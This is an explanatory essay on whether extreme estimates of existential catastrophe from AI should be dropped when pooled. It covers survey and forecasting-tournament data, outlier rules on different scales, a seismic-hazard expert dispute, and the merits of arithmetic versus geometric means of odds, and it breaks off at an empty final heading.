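# Whether outlier estimates of existential catastrophe are noise or tail signal

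## The spread of estimates and the question it raises

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, such as an irreversible loss of control over its own future. Many researchers, executives and commentators have stated a probability that artificial intelligence will cause one, usually called their p(doom). Published values run from zero to above 95%.

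Summarising these values as a plausible range requires deciding whether to include the extremes. "Between 1% and 25%" and "between zero and 99%" are both fair descriptions of what informed people believe, depending on which people count, and they support quite different policies. An extreme estimate may be noise, meaning variation that carries no information about the actual risk, such as the result of a misplaced decimal, a bad argument or a habit of exaggeration. It may also be a tail signal, meaning that one person knows something about an improbable but enormous outcome that the others have missed. Including noise widens the range for no reason, while excluding a tail signal discards the most valuable estimate.

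### Terms

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 5% in human extinction by 2100 thinks the odds against it are about 19 to 1.

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one, most simply by averaging them. Trimming means removing the highest or lowest estimates before pooling them or stating a range. Both give a simpler summary than the raw list. A decision-maker can also use a set of priors instead of reducing the list to one number. A prior is a probability someone holds before seeing new evidence, and the set contains the probability assignments that the decision-maker treats as admissible.

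Suppose three advisers put the risk of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 40%. Averaging gives about 15%, which none of them believes. Trimming the top estimate leaves a range of 0.1% to 5%. A decision-maker who keeps all three as a set of priors evaluates each option under each of them. A safeguard that is worth adopting only if the risk exceeds 1% is justified under two of the estimates but not the third, so the decision-maker needs a further rule. Before applying any such rule, the decision-maker has to choose whose estimates to include, and that choice can determine the result.

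### What public figures have stated

Several well-known people have given estimates at or near zero. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, gave 0% in June 2024. Grady Booch, a software engineer, gave roughly zero in December 2023 and compared it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him. Press coverage in April 2024 put the estimate of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, below 0.01%; LeCun himself described catastrophe as "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The philosopher David Thorstad, pressed for a figure in 2021, gave 0.00002%, or one in five million, for the period to 2070.

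Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the other end of the spread. Lists usually give his p(doom) as "above 95%", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes him as rejecting a polite percentage altogether. The title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its conclusion. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, gives a higher estimate, from 99.9% to 99.999999%.

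Many recent estimates fall between these poles, and 10% is a common figure. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC the same month that 10% within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, as International Business Times reports, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% in a filmed interview and called his figure absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series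 of interviews with current and former laboratory staff. In the same series, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about half.

In June 2024, Hinton gave two estimates. His independent impression, based only on his own reasoning, was above 50%. His all-things-considered estimate, which made room for other people's opinions, was 10% to 20%. Estimates of the second kind already involve a form of pooling before anyone collects them. Lists of public p(doom) values mix the two kinds without labeling them, so some moderate entries may come from people whose own reasoning leads to an extreme estimate.

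### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Quotations from public figures are a poor measure of disagreement because the speakers were not all asked the same question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked its participants a common set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions that resolve within about two years. The others were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general.

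Participants estimated the probability of human extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered dozens of shorter-run questions. The organisers gave them background material, including earlier expert estimates where these existed. Participants then debated in teams and could revise their forecasts. Few changed their minds, despite bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

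For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%. This eightfold gap drew much of the attention, but the disagreement within each group was far larger. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and some answered exactly zero. On an ordinary chart, half of the superforecasters appear as a single clump near 0%, even though one estimate in the clump may be thousands or millions of times another. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million startled readers when he published it, but it would not have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of these superforecasters, though the deadlines differ.

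The 29 AI experts appeared to agree more, but mainly at the low end of the range. Two gave estimates orders of magnitude below the others, which were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. For the earlier deadline of 2030, the experts' estimates also spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest samples come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. In 2023 it asked respondents how likely further progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

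The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so even if all of them had answered exactly 5%, the other half would have needed to average 27.4% to bring the overall mean up to 16.2%. The median describes the typical researcher but ignores how far the upper half's answers are above it, while the mean depends mostly on those answers. Neither choice is neutral, and news stories that say "AI researchers put the risk at X" have usually chosen one without comment.

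AI Impacts collected its next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a mean of 18.3% on the general question. Across three variants of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The same calculation as before puts the upper half's average at 26.6% or more, hardly different from 2023. The mean rose by only two points, much less than the median, which suggests that the typical respondent moved closer to views that a sizeable minority already held.

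Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the respondents gave estimates of 1% or lower, while the top quarter gave estimates from 25% to 100%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which slightly overstates the disagreement, since half of the answers lie between 1% and 25%. The answers come from the one in ten invited researchers who replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought the questions assumed a doomer's perspective.

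Estimates from other groups also differ. Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts one, and their median before the event was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes this partly to who chose to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of posing the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. That result should not count as 241 more opinions, because the models learned from heavily overlapping text, much of it presumably containing the human estimates.

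### Different events, different deadlines

Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates are for different outcomes. Literal extinction requires far more than the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction, and that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to reach all the survivors. The XPT question on extinction excludes catastrophes that leave such survivors, while the AI Impacts question includes permanent disempowerment, in which everyone might live. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave two figures that could each be defended as his estimate: about 20% for human extinction as a result of building powerful AI, and about 50% for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten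 years of building it.

Deadlines matter at least as much. The table gives the XPT's median estimates for AI-caused extinction alongside the newest figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) standing panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the panel about a milder event, in which AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. It asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

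| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022: extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026: over 10% of people die, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026: over 10% of people die, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' median grows by a factor of 3,800 between the first column and the last, though the people and the event are the same. Many public estimates have no deadline, so they could belong in any column or beyond the last one. The same figure can also describe very different levels of alarm. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a single decade. If a 10% risk recurred every decade until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%. The median researcher's 10% in the AI Impacts survey is already the total risk, with no time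 limit.

The last two rows differ only in what they assume about AI progress, and that alone multiplies the risk for 2100 by five. Public figures also attach conditions to their estimates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he was assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who fully agreed with him, but thought it 90% likely that governments would step in and remove the danger, could report a p(doom) of 7%, and the two would appear to disagree sharply on a published list.

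Standardizing definitions would therefore shrink the spread, and anyone compiling a range should do it first, but it would not come close to removing the spread. In the XPT, forecasters all had the same event, deadline and background material and were paid to persuade one another, yet the superforecasters still finished eleven orders of magnitude apart. They may have pictured different policies or rates of AI progress, but those are disagreements about how the world will go, which a forecast is meant to express. At least one of them was wrong by a factor of at least several hundred thousand, since no single value can be closer than that to both ends of the range, and the medians do not help identify which one.

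## What makes an estimate an outlier

Someone who calls an estimate an outlier may mean that it lies far from the others, that its author has no good reasons for it, that its author answered a different question from everyone else, or that hardly any experts share it, even if it is common in the small group under discussion.

People can make all four complaints about a single startling number, so they rarely separate them, but often only some of the complaints apply. Marcus Williams's 70% is far from most published figures, but it is conditional on no regulation or slowdown, so it makes sense to ask him for an estimate without that condition. An answer of 30% in the latest AI Impacts survey is three times the median, but it is not rare, since 26% of the answers were at least 25%. A respondent who writes 5% because it sounds moderate has no reasons for the estimate, but people won't call it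 an outlier.

Distance is less objective than it looks, but it is the only one of these properties that a reader can check from the numbers alone. It is also what "outlier" usually means in statistics, so "outlier estimate" is best reserved for it.

### Distance depends on the scale

Suppose every member of a group puts the risk within a few percentage points of 3%. The table shows how far five other estimates lie from 3%, in percentage points and in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). With base-10 logarithms, a distance of one unit means the odds differ by a factor of ten.

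| Estimate | Odds | Distance from 3% in points | Distance from 3% in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001% | 1 to 100 million | 3 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 6% | 1 to 16 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 92 | 2.8 |
| 99.999999% | 100 million to 1 | 97 | 9.5 |

In percentage points, an estimate of 0.000001% is as close to the group as 6% is, and on an ordinary chart it would look only slightly optimistic. In log-odds, it is more than twice as far from the group as 95% is. The 95% estimate stands out on both scales. The scale also matters at the top of the range, where 95% and Yampolskiy's upper figure of 99.999999% are about five percentage points apart but their odds differ by a factor of about five million.

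Differences in percentage points show how much expected losses change, while differences in log-odds show how much evidence is needed to move from one estimate to another. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, moving from 3% to 0.000001% cuts the expected deaths from 240 million to 80, and moving from there to zero removes only 80 more. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by how many times likelier that evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Someone who starts at 3% needs evidence worth a factor of about three million to get down to 0.000001%, but only a factor of about 600 to get up to 95%. Relative to this group, the extreme optimist is therefore claiming to know far more than the extreme pessimist, which is hard to see on a chart in percentage points.

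Formal rules for flagging outliers do not avoid the problem, because their results can depend on the scale used. One common rule, from the statistician John Tukey, flags any value that lies beyond the middle half of the data by more than one and a half times the span of that half. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, a span of 24 points. Tukey's rule therefore flags answers above 61% or below −35%, which means it cannot flag even an answer of zero as too low. Applied to the log-odds of the same answers, the rule flags those above 98.4% and those below about one in 19,000.

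By this rule, a 95% estimate is an outlier in percentage points but not in log-odds, because the survey respondents' estimates were much more spread out than those of the imaginary group around 3%. The reverse is true of Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. Anyone who removes outliers from a list like this needs to name the scale, because in percentage points, the usual scale, the rule can only remove pessimistic estimates.

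### Expert 5

The best-documented dispute over whether to exclude an expert with extreme estimates comes from earthquake engineering. A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how likely shaking at a site is to exceed a given level in a given period. Engineers use it to decide how much shaking a nuclear facility must withstand. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so many of the inputs there have to come from expert judgment.

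In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) ran a large analysis of eastern nuclear sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran another for a group of utilities that owned nuclear plants. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* (Cornell, 1991) compared their results at about 70 sites. The median estimates were quite similar, but the means and ranges of uncertainty differed widely.

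One member of the Livermore panel caused part of that difference. Livermore had asked several experts for models of attenuation, the weakening of shaking with distance from an earthquake. This member, whom the surviving documents call LLNL-AE5 or expert 5, supplied a model that sharply raised the estimated hazard. Livermore recognised in 1987 that his input could dominate the upper end of its results, especially at sites on rock.

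The mean of several very small probabilities depends mostly on the largest. Cornell explained that estimates of the probability of rare earthquake shaking often differ by a factor of 100 or more. The estimates may be spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale they are skewed toward high values, and the mean is commonly near the 85th percentile.

Most of the public record of the dispute is in the US Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), a standard for the department's sites that includes the supporting calculations and internal reviewers' comments. One appendix, *Outline of Steps to Develop Pseudo-Mean Correction Factor*, compares how wide the two studies' uncertainty ranges are. The table gives the 85th percentile of the estimated hazard divided by the median, for three levels of peak acceleration (g is the acceleration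 due to gravity).

| Peak acceleration | EPRI | Livermore without expert 5 | Livermore with expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1g | 2.99 | 6.84 | 10.82 |
| 0.2g | 3.34 | 7.18 | 11.17 |
| 0.4g | 4.55 | 8.58 | 13.38 |

Removing one expert reduced Livermore's ratio by more than a third at every level. The ratio was still about twice EPRI's, so he did not account for all of the disagreement between the studies. EPRI's narrower range was not necessarily better, because EPRI had chosen three attenuation models after a workshop, and the Department of Energy thought this might have understated the uncertainty.

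An early draft of the department's standard left him out, but the draft of March 1992 put him back. The department explained that including him biased the results toward safety. A final resolution of the differences between the two studies was still 18 months to two years away, and the drafters thought a cautious figure would make engineering assessments more stable until then. If an assessment called for major upgrades to an existing facility, engineers were to repeat it without him.

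Reviewers in three Department of Energy organisations questioned this. In one comment, which the department printed in full, reviewers described the Livermore results with expert 5 as outliers and estimated that including him changed the peak acceleration used for design by about 25–40%. They pointed out that seismic evaluations already add a little caution at many steps, which together can multiply the final demand on a building by two or three. They wanted unbiased inputs, followed by a check on how much the conclusions depended on them.

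Two specialists, Martin McCann and Robin McGuire, also raised technical objections. They questioned how expert 5 had used ground-motion data from the western United States to build a model for the East, and how well that model fitted the existing eastern recordings compared with the models other experts had chosen.

The Department of Energy sided with the reviewers. Its final rule, set out in *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), let engineers keep using an older set of hazard values. Otherwise they took the geometric average of two median accelerations, EPRI's and Livermore's without expert 5, and multiplied it by 1.80, or by 1.65 for the rarest shaking the rule covered. The multiplier allowed for uncertainty that the medians alone would have left out.

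The appendix also gives enough data to calculate how excluding expert 5 changed this multiplier. Cornell's method assumes that uncertainty about the hazard is lognormal, meaning that the hazard's logarithm follows a bell curve. If x is the 85th percentile divided by the median, the mean is the median multiplied by e^((ln x)²/2). At 0.2g, the geometric mean of the two studies' values of x is 6.11 with expert 5 and 4.90 without him. The mean hazard is therefore 5.14 times the median with him and 3.54 times without him, so including him raises it by 45%.

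The effect on the design acceleration was smaller, because strong shaking is so much rarer than moderate shaking that a modest increase in acceleration offsets a large increase in probability. Including him would have raised the multipliers from 1.80 and 1.63 (which the department rounded up to 1.65) to 2.19 and 1.89, increases of 22% and 16%. The reviewers claimed a larger effect, but they were commenting on the draft and may have been comparing different calculations.

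By then expert 5 had altered his model. Preliminary new results for the Department of Energy's Savannah River site in South Carolina gave a lower mean hazard, and the department judged that the old Livermore results matched them better without him than with him. This is only limited support for leaving him out, because his revision was one of three changes. The experts on earthquake frequency had also narrowed their uncertainty, and the attenuation experts had been reconsidering the size of one of their uncertainty terms. A revision alone also doesn't show whether a lone expert changed his model because someone showed him a mistake or because he was tired of being the odd one out.

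The four complaints do not apply equally to expert 5. His model's effects were certainly far from those of the other models. He had reasons for it, but his critics argued that they were bad. Some of the gap may have arisen because the experts understood the question differently, since the revised study asked the attenuation experts to address explicitly what their term for random uncertainty covered. In their published objections, his critics discussed the model's fit and its influence on the results, but did not mention how many other specialists would have accepted it.

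Later reassessments have not settled whether he was right. EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2005) recalculated the hazard at 28 plant sites using newer research. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2008 national hazard maps showed 10–15% less shaking in much of the central and eastern United States than the 2002 maps did. That change is nearly as large as the one the department avoided by leaving him out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later urged the owners of 62 plants to re-evaluate their hazard with a model that replaced those in use since the late 1980s, according to Power Magazine's *Heed New Seismic Model, NRC Tells Nuclear Plants in Central, Eastern U.S.* That model covers where and how often earthquakes start, but the dispute over expert 5 was about how far their shaking carries. The nearest successor to the disputed input is *NGA-East Ground-Motion Characterization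 Model Part I* (2021), whose developers aimed to rely less on expert opinion.

These projects changed data and methods together, so their totals can't show whether one man's model was right. Later earthquakes could in principle test it, because an attenuation model predicts how hard the ground will shake at a given distance, and instruments can record the shaking. Decades without a disaster would not test it, because 30 such years are almost certain whether the annual probability is one in 10,000 or 45% higher.

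### The seismic committee's answer

The department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EPRI later sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of seven specialists, including Cornell, to advise on how to run such studies. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, call the treatment of outlier experts a primary motivation for the procedure they devised.

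They define an outlier expert as one whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. That support is judged by the other panelists and by the integrator, the person or small team who runs the panel and combines its views. An expert with an extreme view and a good argument is therefore not an outlier expert.

The committee's example is a specialist in earthquake occurrence from an earlier study, not expert 5. He was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale of damage, would occur throughout a whole region of the country. The 1997 report places that region in the Northwest, but an article the committee published a year later places it in the Northeast. If he is one of five panelists, he represents a fifth of the panel. The organisers chose him as carefully as the other four, so an integrator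 who later reduces his weight seems to be replacing the panel's judgment with their own.

The committee resolved this by redefining the panel as a sample. The integrator's job is to represent the whole community of informed experts. The dissenting expert might himself agree that only one in a hundred seismicity experts would take such earthquakes seriously. The integrator should then give his position a weight of one in a hundred rather than one in five.

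For example, a community of nine people might have a panel of five, each with a different view. Four of the panelists each have one person outside the panel who agrees with them, and the fifth has no one. Across the whole community, each shared view has a weight of 2/9 and the lone view has a weight of 1/9. Weighting the five panelists equally would give the lone view 1/5, nearly twice its share of the community.

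This lets the integrator ask whether a position is representative, which is much less likely to offend than asking whether it is correct. The later article, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), criticises earlier studies for treating outliers "in an ad hominem way", judging the expert instead of the technical merits of the interpretation. The criticism is a good one, but the article then defines "an outlier expert", so its own definition is still about a person.

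The definition of an outlier depends on the reasons behind a view, but the remedy weights the view by how many people in the community share it. A dissenter with an excellent argument is not an outlier under the definition, but if nobody else shares the view, its community weight is still one in a hundred. The committee reduced this problem by asking what the community would believe if every member had the same information as the panel and the same chance to discuss it. A sound argument ought to win supporters in that hypothetical community, but somebody has to guess how many. A National Research Council panel that reviewed the committee's work doubted that this was possible, writing in National Academies Press' *Summary and Conclusions* that it was "not sure that experts can truly assess the view of the whole informed community".

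Practice has since moved toward judging interpretations by the reasons for them. In 1998 the committee wanted studies to represent the range of interpretations that the informed community would hold. *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2* (Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as capturing the range of "technically defensible interpretations", a phrase that doesn't mention how many people hold them.

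Community weighting also works much better for some numbers than for others. Suppose four panelists put a risk at 3% and a fifth puts it at 95%. Equal weights give an average of 21.4%, and cutting the fifth panelist's weight to one in a hundred lowers it to 3.9%, close to the other four estimates. Now suppose the four put the risk at one in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 100%. With the fifth panelist's weight at one in a hundred, the average is still about 1%, a thousand times higher than the other four estimates.

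Budnitz and colleagues saw no point in reducing the weight of an expert whose hazard estimates were below average, because a low outlier has almost no effect on the mean. That is sensible if only the mean matters, but it means that only experts with high estimates have to defend them. Someone who used the same procedure to compile estimates of existential risk would question a p(doom) of 95% closely and accept 0.000001% without asking for a reason, even though the second estimate is further from the group's view of the evidence.

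### What carries over to existential risk

The committee's attention to mismatched questions is the part of its approach that is easiest to apply to p(doom) estimates. Budnitz and colleagues report that misunderstandings of the problem and its assumptions had been a major source of apparent disagreement in past exercises, including the Livermore and EPRI studies. In their own workshops, the experts still disagreed about which single ground-motion model was best, but after discussing their differences they assigned remarkably similar weights across the whole set of models. Such discussion would also help with p(doom) estimates, but probably less, since the XPT's superforecasters stayed far apart even after months of debating the same question.

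The committee also distinguished between proponents, who argue for one model, and evaluators, who weigh all the credible ones. It wanted evaluators on the panel and asked proponents only to explain their models to the panel. Hinton in effect answered as both when he gave an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate. An extreme figure is less surprising from a proponent, and comparing it with evaluators' figures makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Asking each person for both numbers would take little effort and would show which estimates remain outliers after the people who gave them weigh other people's models.

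The requirement for supporting reasons is harder to apply. Expert 5's critics could compare his model with recordings of real earthquakes, but no comparable record exists for human extinction. The available evidence, such as the behaviour of current AI systems, bears on the question only through an argument about what future systems will be like. Most of the people judging that argument will already disagree with its conclusion. If they treat their disagreement as proof that the dissenter lacks good reasons, anyone far enough from the group counts as unsupported, and the two conditions become one. Judges can reduce this problem by naming the premise or step they reject, so that a third party can check the objection.

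Of these methods, community weighting works worst for existential risk from AI. The committee could refer to a hundred seismicity experts because seismology has recognised training and specialists who know one another's work. For AI risk, several groups could serve as the expert community, and none has an obvious claim to be the informed one. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but extinction also depends on politics, weapons and biology. Superforecasters have proven records, but only on short-run questions. People who study existential risk full time know the arguments best, but many entered the field because they were already worried.

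The choice makes a large difference to the weights. About a quarter of the answers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 25% or higher, as did at least half of those from the 2026 summit on existential security. Among the XPT's superforecasters, whose median was far lower, only a minority of unknown size held that view. The questions were not identical, but better wording would not make these groups agree. Since the same opinion is mainstream in one community and an outlier in another, an integrator who wants to give it a weight first has to decide which people count as informed. The committee's method assumes that this has already been decided.

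## What dropping an extreme estimate does to an average and to a range

Even when everyone agrees on who belongs in a panel, the method used to turn its estimates into an average or a range affects how much the extreme estimates count. In an invented panel of seven, the members put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.000001%, 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 95%, and all of them have the same event and deadline in mind.

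### Three averages of one panel

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. The median is the middle estimate when they are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if their number is even. The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of the n estimates, each expressed as odds. The result, o, converts back to a probability as o/(1+o). Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same answer. In base 10, the panel's log-odds are −8, −3.00, −2.00, −1.51, −1.28, −0.95 and +1.28. Their average is −2.21, which means odds of about 1 to 162, or a probability of 0.6%.

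| Estimates included | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 16.3% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Without 95% | 3.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Without 0.000001% | 19.0% | 4% | 5.4% |
| Without either | 3.8% | 3% | 1.8% |

The 95% estimate makes up five-sixths of the sum behind the arithmetic mean. If the other six people had all answered zero, the mean would still be 13.6%. The lowest estimate adds almost nothing to the sum, so dropping it raises the mean only because the sum is divided by six instead of seven.

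The geometric mean of odds depends on both extremes, but in this panel the low one affects it more because it is further from the other estimates in log-odds. Dropping the 95% estimate cuts the geometric mean to about a quarter, while dropping the 0.000001% estimate multiplies it by almost nine. If the most optimistic member switched to 0.00000001%, the geometric mean would roughly halve and the arithmetic mean would barely change. An estimate of exactly zero, which some of the XPT's superforecasters gave, would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other six estimates.

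The choice between these two averages therefore partly decides how much outliers count. Without removing any estimates, someone can reduce the pessimist's influence by using the geometric mean of odds, or the optimist's by using the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean of odds isn't inherently biased toward low estimates. If the top estimate were Yampolskiy's 99.999999% instead of 95%, it would exactly cancel the bottom one, and the geometric mean would be 5.3%. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 16.3% to 17.0%. The geometric mean tends to be low for existential risk because people who think the risk is tiny often give estimates many orders of magnitude below the middle estimates, while few people who think it is large go above 99%.

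The median changes least when an extreme estimate is dropped, but it is also a form of trimming, because it is the estimate left after repeatedly removing the highest and the lowest. It would still be 3% if the pessimist had said 6%, so it is a poor choice for anyone who suspects that the pessimist knows something the others don't.

The three averages run from 0.6% to 16.3% with both extreme estimates included, and from 1.8% to 3.8% without them. Most of the difference between the methods comes from how they treat those two estimates.

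### The case for the geometric mean of odds

The AI researcher Jaime Sevilla has argued that forecasters should use the geometric mean of odds by default. His main evidence was a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which pooled the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median.

A reader of Sevilla's article then tested the methods on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The test used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130 and the arithmetic mean 0.138,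 so weighting recent forecasts more heavily made a bigger difference than the choice between the two means.

These results are weak evidence about how to treat an estimate like 0.000001%. The Metaculus test only used forecasts from 1% to 99%, and the methods differ much less in the middle of the scale. In Sevilla's simulations, the two means typically differed by no more than three percentage points when the individual estimates were between 10% and 90%. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, with estimates between 5% and 95%, the two means performed about equally well.

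One critic thought the geometric mean might have scored well because the forecasters were underconfident. It usually gives a more extreme result than the arithmetic mean, so it would score better in any group whose members stayed too close to 50%. Sevilla responded by pushing both averages toward 0% or 100% by whatever amount worked best for each. Their Brier scores were then identical, though the geometric mean still did better on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. He admitted that choosing the amount after seeing the outcomes made this a weak test.

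Sevilla also had a theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds. If experts agree about how strongly new evidence bears on a question, it shouldn't matter whether someone pools their estimates and then updates the result, or pools them after each expert has updated. Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds has this property, which statisticians call external Bayesianity.

Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and both agree that a new discovery multiplies the odds by ten. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.5% whether the estimates are averaged before or after the update. The arithmetic mean depends on the order. Averaging first gives 5.05%, which the update raises to 34.7%. Updating first gives 52.6% and 1.0%, which average to 26.8%.

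The critic had a good reply to this apparently serious defect in the arithmetic mean. The mean fails the test only if the experts' weights stay fixed after the discovery, which is also evidence about which expert to trust. The expert who said 10% had considered the discovery more likely, by a factor of about 1.9, and should gain credibility when it is made. Increasing that expert's weight by this factor moves the second result from 26.8% to 34.7%, exactly matching the first.

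Sevilla's last argument was that the arithmetic mean wastes information. Suppose an outsider puts a risk at 10%, and an insider with privileged information puts it at either one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, while the geometric mean of odds is 1.04% in the first and 0.33% in the second. This is persuasive if the person with the extreme estimate is the insider. But whoever pools the estimates, if they know that, would naturally give the insider more weight under either average. If nobody knows who the insider is, the example doesn't show that the extreme estimate deserves so much influence.

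### Ord's counterexample

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the geometric mean of odds can lead to terrible decisions. He imagined a choice between a certain gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with some unknown probability. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the certain gain. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5, less than the certain gain.

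Ord then changed the second expert's estimate to 0.0000001%. The arithmetic mean barely moves, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.001%. Judged by the geometric mean, the gamble would look worse than the certain 10 even if it paid 500,000. Ord called this crazy. If there is an even chance that the first expert is right, the gamble has at least a 5% chance of paying out and is worth at least 25,000, however low the second expert's estimate is.

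The same arithmetic applies to preventing a catastrophe. Under the geometric mean of odds, one forecaster whose estimate is close enough to zero can pull the average so low that almost any precaution looks worthless.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that two competent forecasters would ever disagree that much. In this participant's view, either the forecaster with the tiny estimate has seen something decisive, in which case the estimate deserves a lot of weight, or something has gone badly wrong. Ord replied that scientists often do report such numbers, because they calculate a probability of, say, one in a trillion from a model and don't allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

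Ord did not conclude that the arithmetic mean is always right. In another of his examples, two experts put the chance that an institution will fail in any given year at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of 5.05% implies an average lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric mean of about 1% implies about 100 years. But if the two experts are equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, which is 505 years and comes mostly from the low estimate. The same two estimates therefore justify different pooled probabilities depending on whether the question is how likely the institution is to fail next year or how long it will last.

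Eric Neyman, who studies forecast pooling, showed how the choice of average also depends on which errors matter. Compared with picking one of two experts at random, the arithmetic mean of their forecasts gives the largest guaranteed improvement in the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds gives the largest guaranteed improvement in the logarithmic score. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot under the logarithmic score but very little under the Brier score. Neyman did not think people should simply match the average to the score, and he expected the geometric mean to do better under both. But he argued that someone who does not care about the difference between 1% and 0.01% has less reason to use an average that depends on it.

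No formula that uses only the experts' numbers can be right in every case. Ord proved this with an example in which a jack, a queen and a king are dealt to A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A looks at their own card and says that C has a 50% chance of winning, so A doesn't have the king. B does the same and also says 50%, so B doesn't have it either. C must therefore have the king and is certain to win, but any average of the two estimates is 50%.

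### Considered views and rival models

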